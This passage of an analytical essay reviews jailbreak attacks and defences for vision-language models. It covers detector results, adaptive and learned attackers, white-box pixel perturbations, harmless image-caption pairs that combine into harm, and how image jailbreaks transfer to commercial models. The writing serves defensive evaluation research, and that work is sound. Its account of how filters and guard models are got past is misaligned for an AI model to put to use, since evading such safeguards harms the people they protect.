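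The abstract describes MirrorCheck as resilient to adaptive attacks, which is generous because the detector's accuracy could drop to 55%. The sample also seems to have been small, since every accuracy in this test is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 images. If there were 20 images, the margin of error around 75% would run from roughly 53% to 89%. But Fares and colleagues did publish the numbers that show the problem, including how much the defence depends on hiding the choice of encoder.

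### Unseen attacks and unseen defences

Liang and colleagues built their detector, LoD, to catch jailbreaks it had not been trained on. They trained it on harmless requests and plainly worded harmful ones, then tested it on six published attacks against three VLMs. They measured AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless input. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LoD averaged between 0.97 and 0.98, and its lowest result for any attack was 0.88.

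LoD's strong results on attacks it had not seen before answer a fair criticism of detectors that only recognise familiar ones. But none of the six attacks was designed to evade LoD. Two used white-box access to compute perturbations against a VLM, but neither also tried to keep LoD's risk score low. Liang and colleagues say in their limitations section that they could not anticipate adaptive attacks on the internal values that LoD relies on, and leave those to future work.

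The harmless test inputs came from MM-Vet v2 and the harmful requests mostly from MM-SafetyBench, so a detector might partly be distinguishing the two benchmarks' styles. Similarly, one detector that Carlini and Wagner defeated relied on the black borders of digit images. Liang and colleagues report that other, more complex harmless requests also got low risk scores, which makes reliance on benchmark style less likely but doesn't rule it out.

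The detector's threshold was set so that 90% of about 100 harmless inputs scored below it, so it would flag about 10% of similar inputs. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, the detector would flag roughly 100 harmless requests for each attack it caught. An operator could raise the threshold to reduce these false alarms, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

The defensive image raises a similar question about what the attacker knew. Hao and colleagues computed a faint pattern that leads a VLM to respond as if it had received safety instructions, and added it to every picture. The pattern and written instructions together cut attack success on MM-SafetyBench from 78% to 5% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 92% to 2% for Qwen-VL-Chat. Most of the effect came from the image, since the written instructions alone lowered LLaVA's rate only to 67%.

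Hao's team also tested the defence against perturbations, which succeeded 62% of the time on undefended LLaVA and 1.4% of the time with the defence. The team describes no attempt to recompute the perturbations with the defensive image in place, so the result may only show that the image disrupts perturbations calculated without it. The defence uses one pattern for everyone, and the team found that it works across models, so an attacker who obtained the pattern could prepare for it on every system that uses it.

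### Averages over eight attacks

SafeSteer has some of the lowest attack success rates in this group. Zeng and colleagues tried 40 requests about illegal activity in eight forms each, one plain and seven using published attacks. On LLaVA-1.5, 201 of the 320 attempts (63%) worked without a defence and 19 (6%) worked with SafeSteer. The average success rates with SafeSteer were 2% on MiniGPT-4 and 4% on Qwen2.5-VL.

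An attacker who knows the results would choose the most successful of the eight forms. Against SafeSteer on LLaVA, that was a perturbation attack, which worked on 5 of the 40 requests (12.5%). The gap between the average and the worst case can be far larger. Zeng's team tested an earlier defence, SCANS, on Qwen2.5-VL and recorded an average attack success rate of 13%. Six of the eight forms never succeeded, one worked on 2 requests, and the last worked on all 40. SCANS therefore gave no protection against an attacker who used that last form, even though the average success rate was low.

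Small samples add to the uncertainty. Zero successes in 40 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%, so several of the zeros in these results could hide a weakness that a persistent attacker could exploit.

Zeng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on SafeSteer, but the main paper gives no figures for them and argues from the fixed-attack results that the defence generalises. For harmless requests, it reports that LLaVA's MM-Vet score rose slightly, from 28.1 to 29.8. The AdaShield results showed that a model can score well on MM-Vet and still make many false refusals. MM-Vet does detect extreme cases, such as when the team added a safety message to every request without first checking for risk and the score fell to 9.2.

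Guo and colleagues used text-only screening to show how little sophistication the benchmarks required, not to propose a serious new defence. One version of Llama 3.1 let through only 0.7% of the harmful requests in a collection called VLSafe, although it received no images. The harm in that collection is in the question, so a good score is little evidence of how well a defence handles pictures. The screening did worse on FigStep, where a larger Llama 3.1 let through 35%. That fell to 2.8% when its instructions named the category of harm to look for, but a real operator would not know the category in advance.

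### What later tests found

Other teams have since retested some of these defences, usually to compare them with their own. Liang and colleagues ran MirrorCheck against their six jailbreaks, and its average AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60, close to chance. This isn't a fair test of MirrorCheck's original purpose, which was to detect altered captions. A VLM can accurately describe a picture of harmful text, and the image generated from that description may then match the original, leaving MirrorCheck nothing to detect. But for an operator worried about jailbreaks, this result matters more than MirrorCheck's success at its original task.

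MirrorCheck was inconsistent even against perturbations. Its AUROC for one such attack was 0.91 on LLaVA but 0.35 on Qwen2.5-VL. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate the attacks as safer than harmless inputs.

Hao and colleagues, a rival team, retested ECSO, a defence that replaces suspicious images with written descriptions so that the language model's own refusal training can take effect. Guo's team had listed ECSO among the defences with excellent published scores, but in Hao's test it reduced attack success on MM-SafetyBench only from 78% to 74% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. Hao's team may have set it up poorly or used a stricter judge. Either way, ECSO lost most of its apparent benefit even though nobody had designed an attack to defeat it.

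Such comparisons usefully give a defence's competitors a reason to look for its failures. But a comparison table only requires running the same published attacks on every defence, so the comparisons rarely give competitors a reason to study the defence closely, and the result is a second static test.

### A learned attacker and four defences

In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (August 2026), Cui, Pang and colleagues used a much stronger attacker, a model they trained against OpenAI's GPT-4o with no added defence. The attacker had black-box access and two rounds of interaction for each of 1,680 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench. Another model scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and scores of 4 or 5 counted as successes. Rescoring with a different judge hardly changed the results.

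The attacker succeeded on 82% of the requests. Cui's team then put four defences around GPT-4o, one at a time: two that work on the prompt (AdaShield and VLMGuard-R1) and two guard models (Llama Guard 4 and LlavaGuard). When a guard model was in place, an attack counted as a success only if the harmful answer also got past the guard. The table compares the learned attacker with the strongest earlier attack in the study, which had three rounds per request.

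| Defence around GPT-4o | Strongest earlier attack | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 82% |
| AdaShield | 48% | 53% |
| VLMGuard-R1 | 43% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 41% | 54% |
| LlavaGuard | 50% | 64% |

Each defence reduced the learned attacker's success rate, VLMGuard-R1 by two-fifths and LlavaGuard by about a fifth, but at least about half of the attacker's requests still succeeded. The milder categories in MM-SafetyBench do not explain these high success rates. With Llama Guard 4 in place, the attacker succeeded on 61% of requests about illegal activity and 53% of those about physical harm, compared with 56% of those about financial advice.

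The ranking of the defences also depended on the attack. Of the four, Llama Guard 4 looked best against the earlier attack and VLMGuard-R1 looked best against the learned one. Someone choosing a defence from the earlier attack's results would have picked one that performed worse than VLMGuard-R1 against the stronger, learned attack.

Cui and colleagues trained their attacker only against GPT-4o without the four defences, then reused it against each defence "without any additional tuning or defense-specific adaptation". The attacker could respond to what it saw in its two rounds, but it could not learn the weaknesses of AdaShield or Llama Guard 4 from one request to the next. These results therefore do not come from an adaptive test of the defences, even though the study is about an attacker that adapts.

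The percentages are therefore the minimum that an attacker with the same resources could achieve, because they could train against a particular defence and go back to the original attacker if that didn't help. How much the extra training would add is unknown. Knowing the defence's design helped the attacker against MELON, a text defence, but that attacker had hundreds of queries per scenario, and a similar gain isn't guaranteed here.

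This lower bound applies only under similar conditions. The attacker trained on requests from the same benchmark it was tested on, which could have inflated its scores, although it also reached 88% on a separate benchmark, SafeBench. Ordinary users don't have a specially trained attacking model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the same defences might do better around a newer model. However, without those defences, the attacker succeeded on 79% of requests to Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 83% of requests to ByteDance's Seed 2.0, neither of which was used in its training.

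In the same study, Cui's team sent GPT-4o the images that come with MM-SafetyBench, and only 10% of the requests succeeded without any added defence. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the rate was under 4%. These fixed images once made VLMs look almost defenceless, but now make them look fairly secure. GPT-4o alone looks safer on them than older models did with AdaShield in some published tests. Yet the learned attacker succeeded about five times as often against GPT-4o with AdaShield as the fixed images did against GPT-4o with no added defence.

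Cui's study is the closest of these to the large retest of text-model defences by Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to the defences they tested. None of the VLM studies described here does that for a comparable group of defences. The evidence that VLM defences fail against informed attackers therefore still depends partly on premise 3 of the argument for informed testing, that VLM defences resemble text and image-classification defences. MirrorCheck's fall from 90% to 55% supports that premise directly, but the result comes from one small test of one detector.

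### Developers' tests of image input

Companies that sell access to VLMs run their own tests and can examine safeguards that outsiders cannot see. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes separate tests for images and for jailbreaks.

To test Astra on images, OpenAI reused an evaluation it had introduced with ChatGPT Agent. The evaluation sends the model forbidden requests that combine text and images, and checks whether the responses are safe. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a decline on hateful content was small enough to be due to chance. Reuse makes it easier to compare models over time, but it also suggests that the test is static, and the card mentions no attacker who changes the images in response to Astra's answers.

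The jailbreak tests are more demanding. One uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, which attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the set tests more than Astra's resistance to familiar attacks. It still measures how well attacks written for older models transfer to Astra, and Jain, Hartmann and Li found such transfer to be unreliable.

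In the other jailbreak test, attackers hold a conversation with Astra and change their approach as it responds. OpenAI counts the model as successful for a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is close to Kerckhoffs's standard because it scores the defence on the attacker's best attempt and shows how the result changes with the budget. Astra improved on earlier models in this test too. But the description does not mention images, so we can't tell whether the attackers could use them.

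Evaluators outside the companies have also tested several VLMs together. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers seven models and includes requests that combine images and text. It uses benchmarks and established jailbreak attacks, which makes the models easier to compare but doesn't require attacks designed for a particular model's safeguards.

OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers and other safeguards used in production. This is a sensible way to test the refusal training, but it probably makes the model look weaker than the service customers use. OpenAI says the additional safeguards make jailbreaks much more difficult. To check that claim for images, testers would have to attack the complete service and know enough about the classifiers to choose images the classifiers are likely to miss.

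## What image input changes

Premise 3 of the argument for informed testing is that VLM defences resemble the text filters and image classifiers that adaptive attackers have already defeated. The direct evidence for this comes from one small test of MirrorCheck, so it helps to look at the input. A VLM takes in images like a classifier, follows instructions like a text model, and must also work out what the image and the words mean together. Some consequences of this make Kerckhoffs's standard stricter than it is for text, and others only make a proper test harder to carry out. One consequence may justify relaxing the standard slightly for models whose weights are private.

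### Small steps in pixels, jumps between words

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Anyone can raise or lower one of these numbers by one or two, and people will rarely notice. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because altering a question requires replacing one token with another, and the nearest alternative may mean something different.

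White-box attackers can read the effect of changing each number from the gradient. Let gᵢ be that effect, or slope, for number i, measured on the log odds of a harmful answer. If the attacker can move every number by at most ε, and the slopes stay roughly constant over so short a distance, then

largest change in log odds ≈ ε × ∑ᵢ |gᵢ|

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, every slope has a size of 0.001, and ε is 4/255, about 1.6% of the range. Moving one number by ε changes the log odds by only 0.000016. Moving every number by ε, each in the direction that raises the log odds, raises them by about 2.4, enough to increase the probability of a harmful answer from 10% to 54%. Random noise of the same size would typically change the log odds by only about 0.006, because most of its effects cancel out. The slopes are invented, but the gap between 2.4 and 0.006 explains why a model that handles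 grainy photographs well may still fail against an attacker who has its weights.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023) compared attacks through text and through images when open VLMs were new. The attackers had white-box access and tried to make models produce toxic phrases. In the text attacks, they used two existing search methods to choose up to 30 tokens. Against Vicuna, whose developers had trained it to avoid such language, the better method succeeded at most 8% of the time and the other at most 1%.

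Those figures could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the searches were weak. To find out, the team built puzzles with known solutions. They used brute force to find short texts that made GPT-2, an older and easier model, produce a particular unlikely word, then tested whether the search methods could find any text with the same effect. The better method solved 11% of the puzzles and the other 3%. With ten times as many tokens, the methods still solved only 31% and 10%. Vicuna's good score was therefore poor evidence that it was robust.

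With images, the attack worked every time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, which is built around Vicuna. LLaVA needed changes to the image only a fifth to a third as large as the others did, so the details of how developers connect the components matter. The test was lenient because an answer counted as toxic if the chosen phrase appeared anywhere in it. It showed that an attacker could control the model's words, which is easier than getting useful instructions for a crime.

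Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, made a closer comparison by attacking one model, MiniGPT-4, through images and through text. An image takes up 32 positions in the model's input, so they gave the text attack 32 tokens. Each attack produced a single input, which the team reused with 40 harmful requests. People read ten answers to each request and judged whether the model had complied.

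| Kind of request | Ordinary picture | Attack text | Attack image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on social groups | 26% | 59% | 79% |
| Disinformation | 49% | 69% | 91% |
| Violence and crime | 50% | 24% | 84% |
| Hostility to humanity as a whole | 20% | 27% | 63% |

The text attack used about 12 times as much computation as the image attack and did worse in every category. For violence and crime, it made the model less compliant than an ordinary picture did. The attack image could take any pixel values, so it did not have to look like a normal photograph, which matters to only some attackers.

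Qi and colleagues also counted the possible inputs. There are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ images of this size, compared with at most 10¹²⁸ texts of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Both sets are too large to search exhaustively, so the slopes, which show the attacker how to change the input, matter more than the difference in size. The team did not claim that images must always be easier to attack, since someone might invent a better way to search through text.

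Text attacks improved quickly. GCG, a text attack that other researchers published in 2023, jailbroke several commercial models, and by 2025 Nasr's team was defeating most text defences it tried. The gap that the two studies measured in 2023 existed partly because image attacks were more mature than text attacks.

However, white-box image attacks have kept working on newer models. In *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), changing pixel values by at most 4/255 raised the success rate of harmful requests from AdvBench, a common collection, from 2% to 99% on Qwen2-VL and from under 1% to 88% on DeepSeek-VL. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports average success rates between 84% and 98% on Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

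A failed image attack can mislead a tester. Wang and colleagues could not make LLaVA produce exact sentences of their choosing with the standard search method, and succeeded only after replacing it. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports a targeted attack that reached success rates above 45% on Granite-Vision but stayed around 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Wang's attack, however, jailbroke the related Phi-3 on more than 99% of AdvBench requests. These results don't contradict each other, because the attacks had different goals and the models are not identical. But the 2% reflects the choice of attack as much as the model, so it doesn't show that the Phi models are robust.

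A defender also can't solve the problem by blocking known attack images, because the blocklist would have to include a continuous range of variants. Zhang's team took two images that jailbroke Qwen3-VL-8B and found a continuous series of images between them. All 21 samples from the series worked, compared with 12 of 21 simple blends of the two originals.

Good results on text tests do not show that a model's defences will hold against attacks through images. A text test covers only the sequences of vectors that words from a fixed list can produce. An image encoder and projector can give the language model vectors that match no word, which refusal training on text may not have covered. The standard therefore requires an operator who adds image input to a well-tested text model to test the defences again with attacks on the pixels, even if nothing else has changed.

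### Harmless pictures with harmless captions

The caption "You smell just like this" is a compliment under a picture of a rose and an insult under a picture of a skunk. Changing the caption to "You smell nothing like this" reverses both meanings. Facebook's Hateful Memes benchmark, released in 2020, contains nastier examples in which a harmless picture and a harmless caption combine to attack a group of people.

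| Picture | Caption | Meaning together | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | "You smell just like this" | Compliment | Allow |
| Skunk | "You smell just like this" | Insult | Block |
| Rose | "You smell nothing like this" | Insult | Block |
| Skunk | "You smell nothing like this" | Compliment | Allow |

Suppose an operator wants to block insults and uses one filter for pictures and another for captions, blocking a message if either filter flags its part. Each picture and each caption appears in one compliment and one insult. If the filters never block a compliment, they have to accept both pictures and both captions, so both insults get through. If they stop both insults, they also block at least one compliment. Blocking only when both filters flag their parts doesn't work either, because stopping both insults would require flagging both pictures and both captions, which would block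 the compliments too.

Giving each part a danger score and adding the scores does not help. Let a be the score for a picture, b the score for a caption and t the threshold for blocking. Blocking the two insults requires

a(skunk) + b(just like) > t
a(rose) + b(nothing like) > t

and allowing the two compliments requires

a(rose) + b(just like) ≤ t
a(skunk) + b(nothing like) ≤ t

Adding the first two lines gives a total above 2t, and adding the last two gives a total of at most 2t. But both totals contain the same four scores, so they must be equal. No choice of scores satisfies all four conditions, however much data the developers use to train the filters.

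Many real cases are easier than this. If only one of the four combinations is harmful, adding the filters' scores can separate it from the rest. But the operator doesn't choose the cases, and an attacker who knows that the filters work separately can look for harder combinations. Zhang and colleagues note that attackers can put harmful intent in the picture, in the text or in the interplay between them. An attacker can exploit the interplay without the filters' weights, knowing only that the filters work separately. Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that an enemy has this kind of information about the design.

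A joint filter needs enough information about the picture and the text to determine what they mean together. Here it must identify the animal as a skunk and recognise that "this" refers to it. Two verdicts of "safe" from separate filters don't include that information. The joint filter need not process pixels, since it could be a text filter that takes the caption and a written description of the picture. This works if the description mentions a skunk, but not if it mentions only a small animal on a lawn. In a conversation, the filter also needs earlier pictures and questions, because a user can send the two halves of a request several messages apart.

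Checking the model's answer catches some cases missed by filters that check the picture and the question separately, because the model has combined the two by the time it answers. A text filter can recognise instructions for making a toxic gas without the photograph, but it needs the rest of the exchange to assess an answer such as "Yes, the second one".

Image input makes the standard harder to apply, though it does not change what the standard demands. Testers cannot score pictures and questions separately and combine the results. A thousand pictures and a thousand questions make a million pairs, most of them meaningless, and testers have to find the ones that matter. They also need harmless pairs made from the same pictures and questions. Otherwise, a filter that blocks a picture regardless of the question could score very well.

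### The picture that reaches the model

Researchers often attack a model directly, giving it the exact image they calculated. A deployed service usually resizes an image before passing it to the model, and may also crop or compress it. Each of these steps changes the pixel values on which a perturbation depends.

Testing a model without its defences can make an attack look more dangerous than it is. Qi and colleagues tried cleaning their attack images by adding noise and having an image generator redraw the result. With an ordinary picture, an automatic classifier found some form of toxicity in 35% of MiniGPT-4's outputs on a set of provocative prompts. One attack image raised this to 67%, and cleaning brought it back to between 30% and 39%, depending on the amount of noise. Cleaning was less effective against a fainter perturbation, which raised the rate to 54% before cleaning and left it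 between 38% and 50% afterwards.

Redrawing a picture changes it far more than the resizing that an ordinary service does, so these results give little indication of how many attacks would survive a normal upload. The team also calculated the attack images without the cleaning step, so the test was static in that respect. An attacker who knew about the cleaning could have accounted for it, which is how Athalye's team broke a random resizing defence in 2018.

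Compression needs particular care because its rounding can obfuscate the gradients that guide an attacker's search. If perturbations fail after compression, the compression may be a real obstacle, or the search may have failed only because its gradients were unreliable.

A bare-model test can also miss weaknesses that the surrounding software creates. Suppose a guard model checks an uploaded photograph of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels, and the VLM then receives a version reduced to 800 by 600. The VLM gets 480,000 pixels instead of 3 million, so the two models may in effect be processing different pictures. Resizing can remove detail that the guard relied on and bring out patterns that were unremarkable at full size. Cropping can remove the part of a picture that gave the rest its meaning. A developer who tests the guard and the VLM on the same prepared image will find none of these problems.

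The ordinary processing in commercial services does not reliably remove perturbations from images. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples that its researchers submitted through the standard browser interfaces of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three models described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. The examples were selected, so they do not establish a success rate, and the researchers were trying to get wrong descriptions, not harmful instructions.

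Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker knows the system's design, which includes its settings for resizing and compressing images. Testers therefore have to send the original file through the same steps as a customer's upload and let the attacker adapt to those steps. This makes the standard harder to meet in practice, though no stricter or looser. Results also stay valid for less time, because an operator who changes the image size has changed the system that the testers examined.

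### Jailbreaks that stayed on one model

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their leading models, so outsiders who want to use gradients have to build attack images on a public model and rely on them transferring to the private one. Hidden weights give little protection if such images usually transfer, but if they rarely do, white-box results such as Qi's exaggerate the danger to a private model.

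The largest study of this question, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), found very little transfer among more than 40 open VLMs. The team calculated images that would each make a model answer many different harmful requests, and had Claude 3 Opus score whether the answers were both harmful and helpful to someone with bad intentions. Every image jailbroke the model it was made to attack. When the team made images against 30 models one at a time, none of the images worked on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model.

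Attacking several models at once is a common way to improve transfer, so the team also optimized each image against a group of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

The exceptions involved closely related models. When two VLMs started from identical components and differed only in some extra training data, an image made for the first raised the second's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first. An image also lost its effect as the model it was made for was trained further. However, images made using eight models closely related to a target, but not the target itself, worked almost as well on the target as a direct attack. This failed when the target's developers had trained its projector in a separate first stage.

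Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image attacks may transfer badly between models because there are so many possible images. Their 512 by 512 pixel images allow roughly 10 to the power of 1.9 million possibilities, compared with about 10¹⁰⁰ for the short texts that GCG searches. With that many options, an attacker can always find an image that exploits the peculiarities of the models under attack, without having to find a weakness that models share. The large number of options, which makes white-box image attacks easy, would then also make them hard to reuse on other models.

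### An explanation from the models' internal coordinates

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation. Two models could give the same output for every input but arrange their internal values differently, like two maps of a town with different directions at the top. Any change to the input would affect both models equally, but the same change made directly to their internal values would not, just as moving up the page leads to different places on the two maps.

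In their mathematical version, a model computes its score by multiplying its internal values by a list of weights w. Adding a change δ to those values alters the score by w · δ. In the second model, whose coordinates differ by a rotation Q, the same δ alters the score by w · (Qδ). If the attacker chooses the best δ of a given size for the first model, and Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the average size of the effect on the second model, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is about

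√(2 / (πH))

For H = 4,096, a plausible size for a language model, that is a little over 1%. The effect is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a VLM much like a change to its internal values, because the projector inserts vectors straight into the language model, bypassing the shared list of tokens that text passes through. In their tests, text jailbreaks calculated on two VLMs worked on up to 100% of requests to some of the 14 other models, but on none for some models. Image jailbreaks transferred only when the models' projectors produced vectors with a similar geometry.

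The explanation fits these results, but it depends on where one draws the line between input and internals. Pixels are also input, and pixel perturbations do transfer between image classifiers. The explanation also implies that the protection could fade, because if developers use the same public encoders and train them in similar ways, their models' internal geometry may become more similar.

### Reports of successful transfer

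Several later papers report attacks that transfer. The most direct challenge to Schaeffer's result is UltraBreak, from *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026). They computed a single image using one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and used it with many harmful requests on other models. They accompanied the image with fixed wording, and also tested that wording without the image. The table gives success rates on AdvBench for four target models.

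| Target model | No attack | Added words only | Added words and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2% | 10% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | Under 1% | 36% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 21% | 91% | 93% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2% | 2% | 30% |

The image clearly transferred to three of the four models. On LLaVA it added almost nothing, because the words alone already worked on 91% of requests. A study reporting only the last column would have counted LLaVA as the best example of image transfer, when it is the worst. The harmful answers also varied in quality. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they were, Qwen-VL-Chat averaged 0.55 under attack and GLM-4.1V only 0.19.

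UltraBreak succeeded with an average of 32% of requests on three small commercial models (GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), compared with 20% without an attack. The team had left out the most harmful requests. Judging by the percentages, they tested about 50 requests per model, which is too few to show a clear effect on any single model, but the combined increase is probably real.

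*Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports average success rates of 17% on GPT-4o, 30% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% on Gemini 1.5 Pro for attack images computed using Qwen-VL. An earlier attack had success rates between 6% and 12%. Results varied widely between collections of requests, from 11% to 59% on Gemini. The comparison shows that the newer attack is stronger than the older one, but not how often the models would have complied with an ordinary picture.

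In October 2026, Zhang's team reported success rates on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that were 25 and 27 percentage points higher than those of FigStep, the collection of requests presented as images of text. Besides using a public model, their attackers trained small helper models on the target's responses to earlier attack images. A customer with an account could realistically do this, but the method combines transfer with feedback from the target, so the results don't show how well transfer works alone.

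Other papers report higher success rates for attacks with a different goal. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash with images altered so that the model would perceive them as similar to a different picture. The attack succeeded 67% of the time on average. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) judges whether an attack succeeded by asking the model if a picture and a text match, and found GPT-5 models harder to fool than GPT-4.1 models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found direct transfer less effective on commercial models than on open ones, and attributes this to commercial models differing more from the model used to develop the attack.

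### How far the findings conflict

Making a model misdescribe an image is easier than jailbreaking it. The attacker only has to change the image encoder's output, and the language model will then describe the wrong thing. Refusal training does not prevent this, because describing a dog is harmless. A jailbreak has to make the language model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The 67% figure for misdescription is therefore compatible with Schaeffer's failure to transfer jailbreaks. The figure matters for planted images that mislead an innocent user, and much less for a user who wants forbidden instructions.

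The studies also differ in how they measure success. Schaeffer's team examined an earlier claim of successful transfer by Niu and colleagues, who had counted any answer that did not begin with a refusal phrase as a jailbreak, even if it was nonsense. When Schaeffer's team sent the request from one of the published examples, a fake news story about a politician, to the same model without an image, the output was nearly the same. Qi's transfer results are also limited by their measure, the share of toxic outputs. An image made for MiniGPT-4 raised that share on LLaVA from 9% to 18%, which is a real effect, but a toxic output is not necessarily a useful answer to a harmful request.

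UltraBreak is harder to reconcile with the 2024 study, because it had the same goal, compared its results with a no-attack baseline, and used a judge that checked whether the answers met the request. It shows that image jailbreaks can transfer between different families of models, which Schaeffer's team never claimed was impossible. They wrote that they had failed "despite serious efforts" and that tighter constraints on the search might produce better results. UltraBreak constrains its search, and when Cui's team removed the constraints, average success on the four target models fell from 58% to 30%.

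When an attack fails to transfer to another model, the failure may reflect the methods available at the time. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested many published attacks on image classifiers, using the same source model and the same limit on perturbations. One early method fooled a classifier called ViT with 7.5% of its images, and a later one did so with 46%. Newer methods still have limits. *FORCE* (2025), which also aimed to improve transfer, reached only 11% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Llama 3.2, and attacking two models together did not reliably help.

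These results suggest that image jailbreaks transfer less readily than text jailbreaks, that the difference is shrinking, and that keeping weights private still makes attacks less successful. White-box attacks on open models often succeed more than 80% of the time. The pure transfer attacks on commercial models had average success rates between about 16% and 42%, and some of those successes would have occurred without any attack. The two groups of attacks used different models and requests, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

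This is the only way image input may loosen the standard. An operator that keeps its weights private can reasonably report how its defences perform against attackers without the weights, alongside the white-box result, and can expect them to perform better against those attackers. That doesn't settle whether operators should rely on keeping weights secret. The operator also can't assume that transfer will fail, because the attacks have improved within two years and attackers can use the service's responses to guide them. A company that trains a public model a little further and keeps the result private can't claim the same exception, because Schaeffer's team needed only close relatives of the target for their attacks to transfer.

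## What counts as an attack and what counts as a success

Keeping weights private limits what an attacker can do, but a test also needs a rule for deciding whether the attacker has succeeded. Katz and Lindell, in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, write that a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". Kerckhoffs's principle helps specify the attacker's power by granting full knowledge of the design, but it doesn't specify the break. Cryptographers have agreed on what a break is, whereas nobody has an equally exact definition of harmful output.

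### How cryptographers define a break

Katz and Lindell often asked students when a cipher is secure. A common first answer was that no attacker can find the key, but a "cipher" that sends the message unchanged would pass because it never uses the key. The next answer was that no attacker can find the whole message, which would allow a cipher to reveal 90% of an employment contract, possibly including the salary. Students then proposed that no attacker can find any single character, but the cipher could still reveal whether the salary is above $100,000. Their fourth answer was that an attacker must learn nothing meaningful. This fails because what is meaningful depends on how people use the cipher.

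The accepted definition of secure encryption requires that an attacker cannot work out anything about a message from its encrypted form, except perhaps its length. Cryptographers express this as a game in which the attacker chooses two messages of the same length and the tester tosses a coin to decide which one to encrypt. The attacker then sees the encrypted message and guesses which of the two it is.

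advantage = | P(correct guess) − ½ |

Someone who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0. The cipher is broken if any attacker with feasible computing power has more than a negligible advantage. If a cipher leaked whether a salary was above $100,000, for example, the attacker could submit one contract with a salary above that figure and one with a salary below it, and win every time. An attacker who can recover messages or the key also wins, so the game covers those breaks too. Scoring the game only requires comparing the guesses with the coin tosses.

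Rogaway (2004) argues in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* that definitions have changed cryptography more than new algorithms or proofs have. A definition can still leave out something important. Katz and Lindell describe ciphers with valid security proofs that were broken on smart cards because attackers could work out the key by measuring the card's power use. The security definition had not allowed for that measurement, but it made the gap easy to identify, and cryptographers could extend the definition to cover it.

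### Why harmful output is harder to define

The cryptographic definition requires that the attacker learn nothing, so it doesn't need to specify which information is meaningful. That is reasonable for a cipher, which should reveal nothing to people without the key. But a VLM has to give strangers useful answers, so its developers must separate harmful information from the rest, which leaves them with something like the students' fourth answer.

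In the cleaning-product example, an answer that warns a householder against mixing two products also tells a malicious user which ones to mix. Researchers also disagree about whether dangerous instructions have to work for an attack to succeed. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automatic judges, people labelled an answer harmful if the model complied with a harmful request, even if its instructions would have failed. Schaeffer's team instead had its judge consider whether an answer would help someone with bad intentions. A useless recipe for a poison would count as a successful jailbreak in the first study but probably not in the second. Both rules are reasonable, but the first measures whether the model's refusals held and the second how much danger resulted.

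Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that such problems are holding back the whole field of adversarial machine learning (ML) for large language models (LLMs). They think attacks on these models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on classifiers were.

Attacks, like harm, are hard to define. If a user asks a model to repeat a dangerous text they typed in, the model produces harmful output, but the user has gained nothing. A VLM that transcribes a photographed page raises the same problem. Attackers can't search through text in small, continuous steps, and people still find better attacks than software does. Defenders therefore lack a strong automatic attack to train against, and they can't prove that a defence resists a set of attacks that nobody has defined. Evaluation is also difficult because judges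 make mistakes, no single test measures whether a model is still useful, and companies update their models without notice, which prevents others from repeating a test.

For VLMs, the search problem is less severe, since white-box attackers can adjust pixels continuously. The problems of definition and evaluation apply in full.

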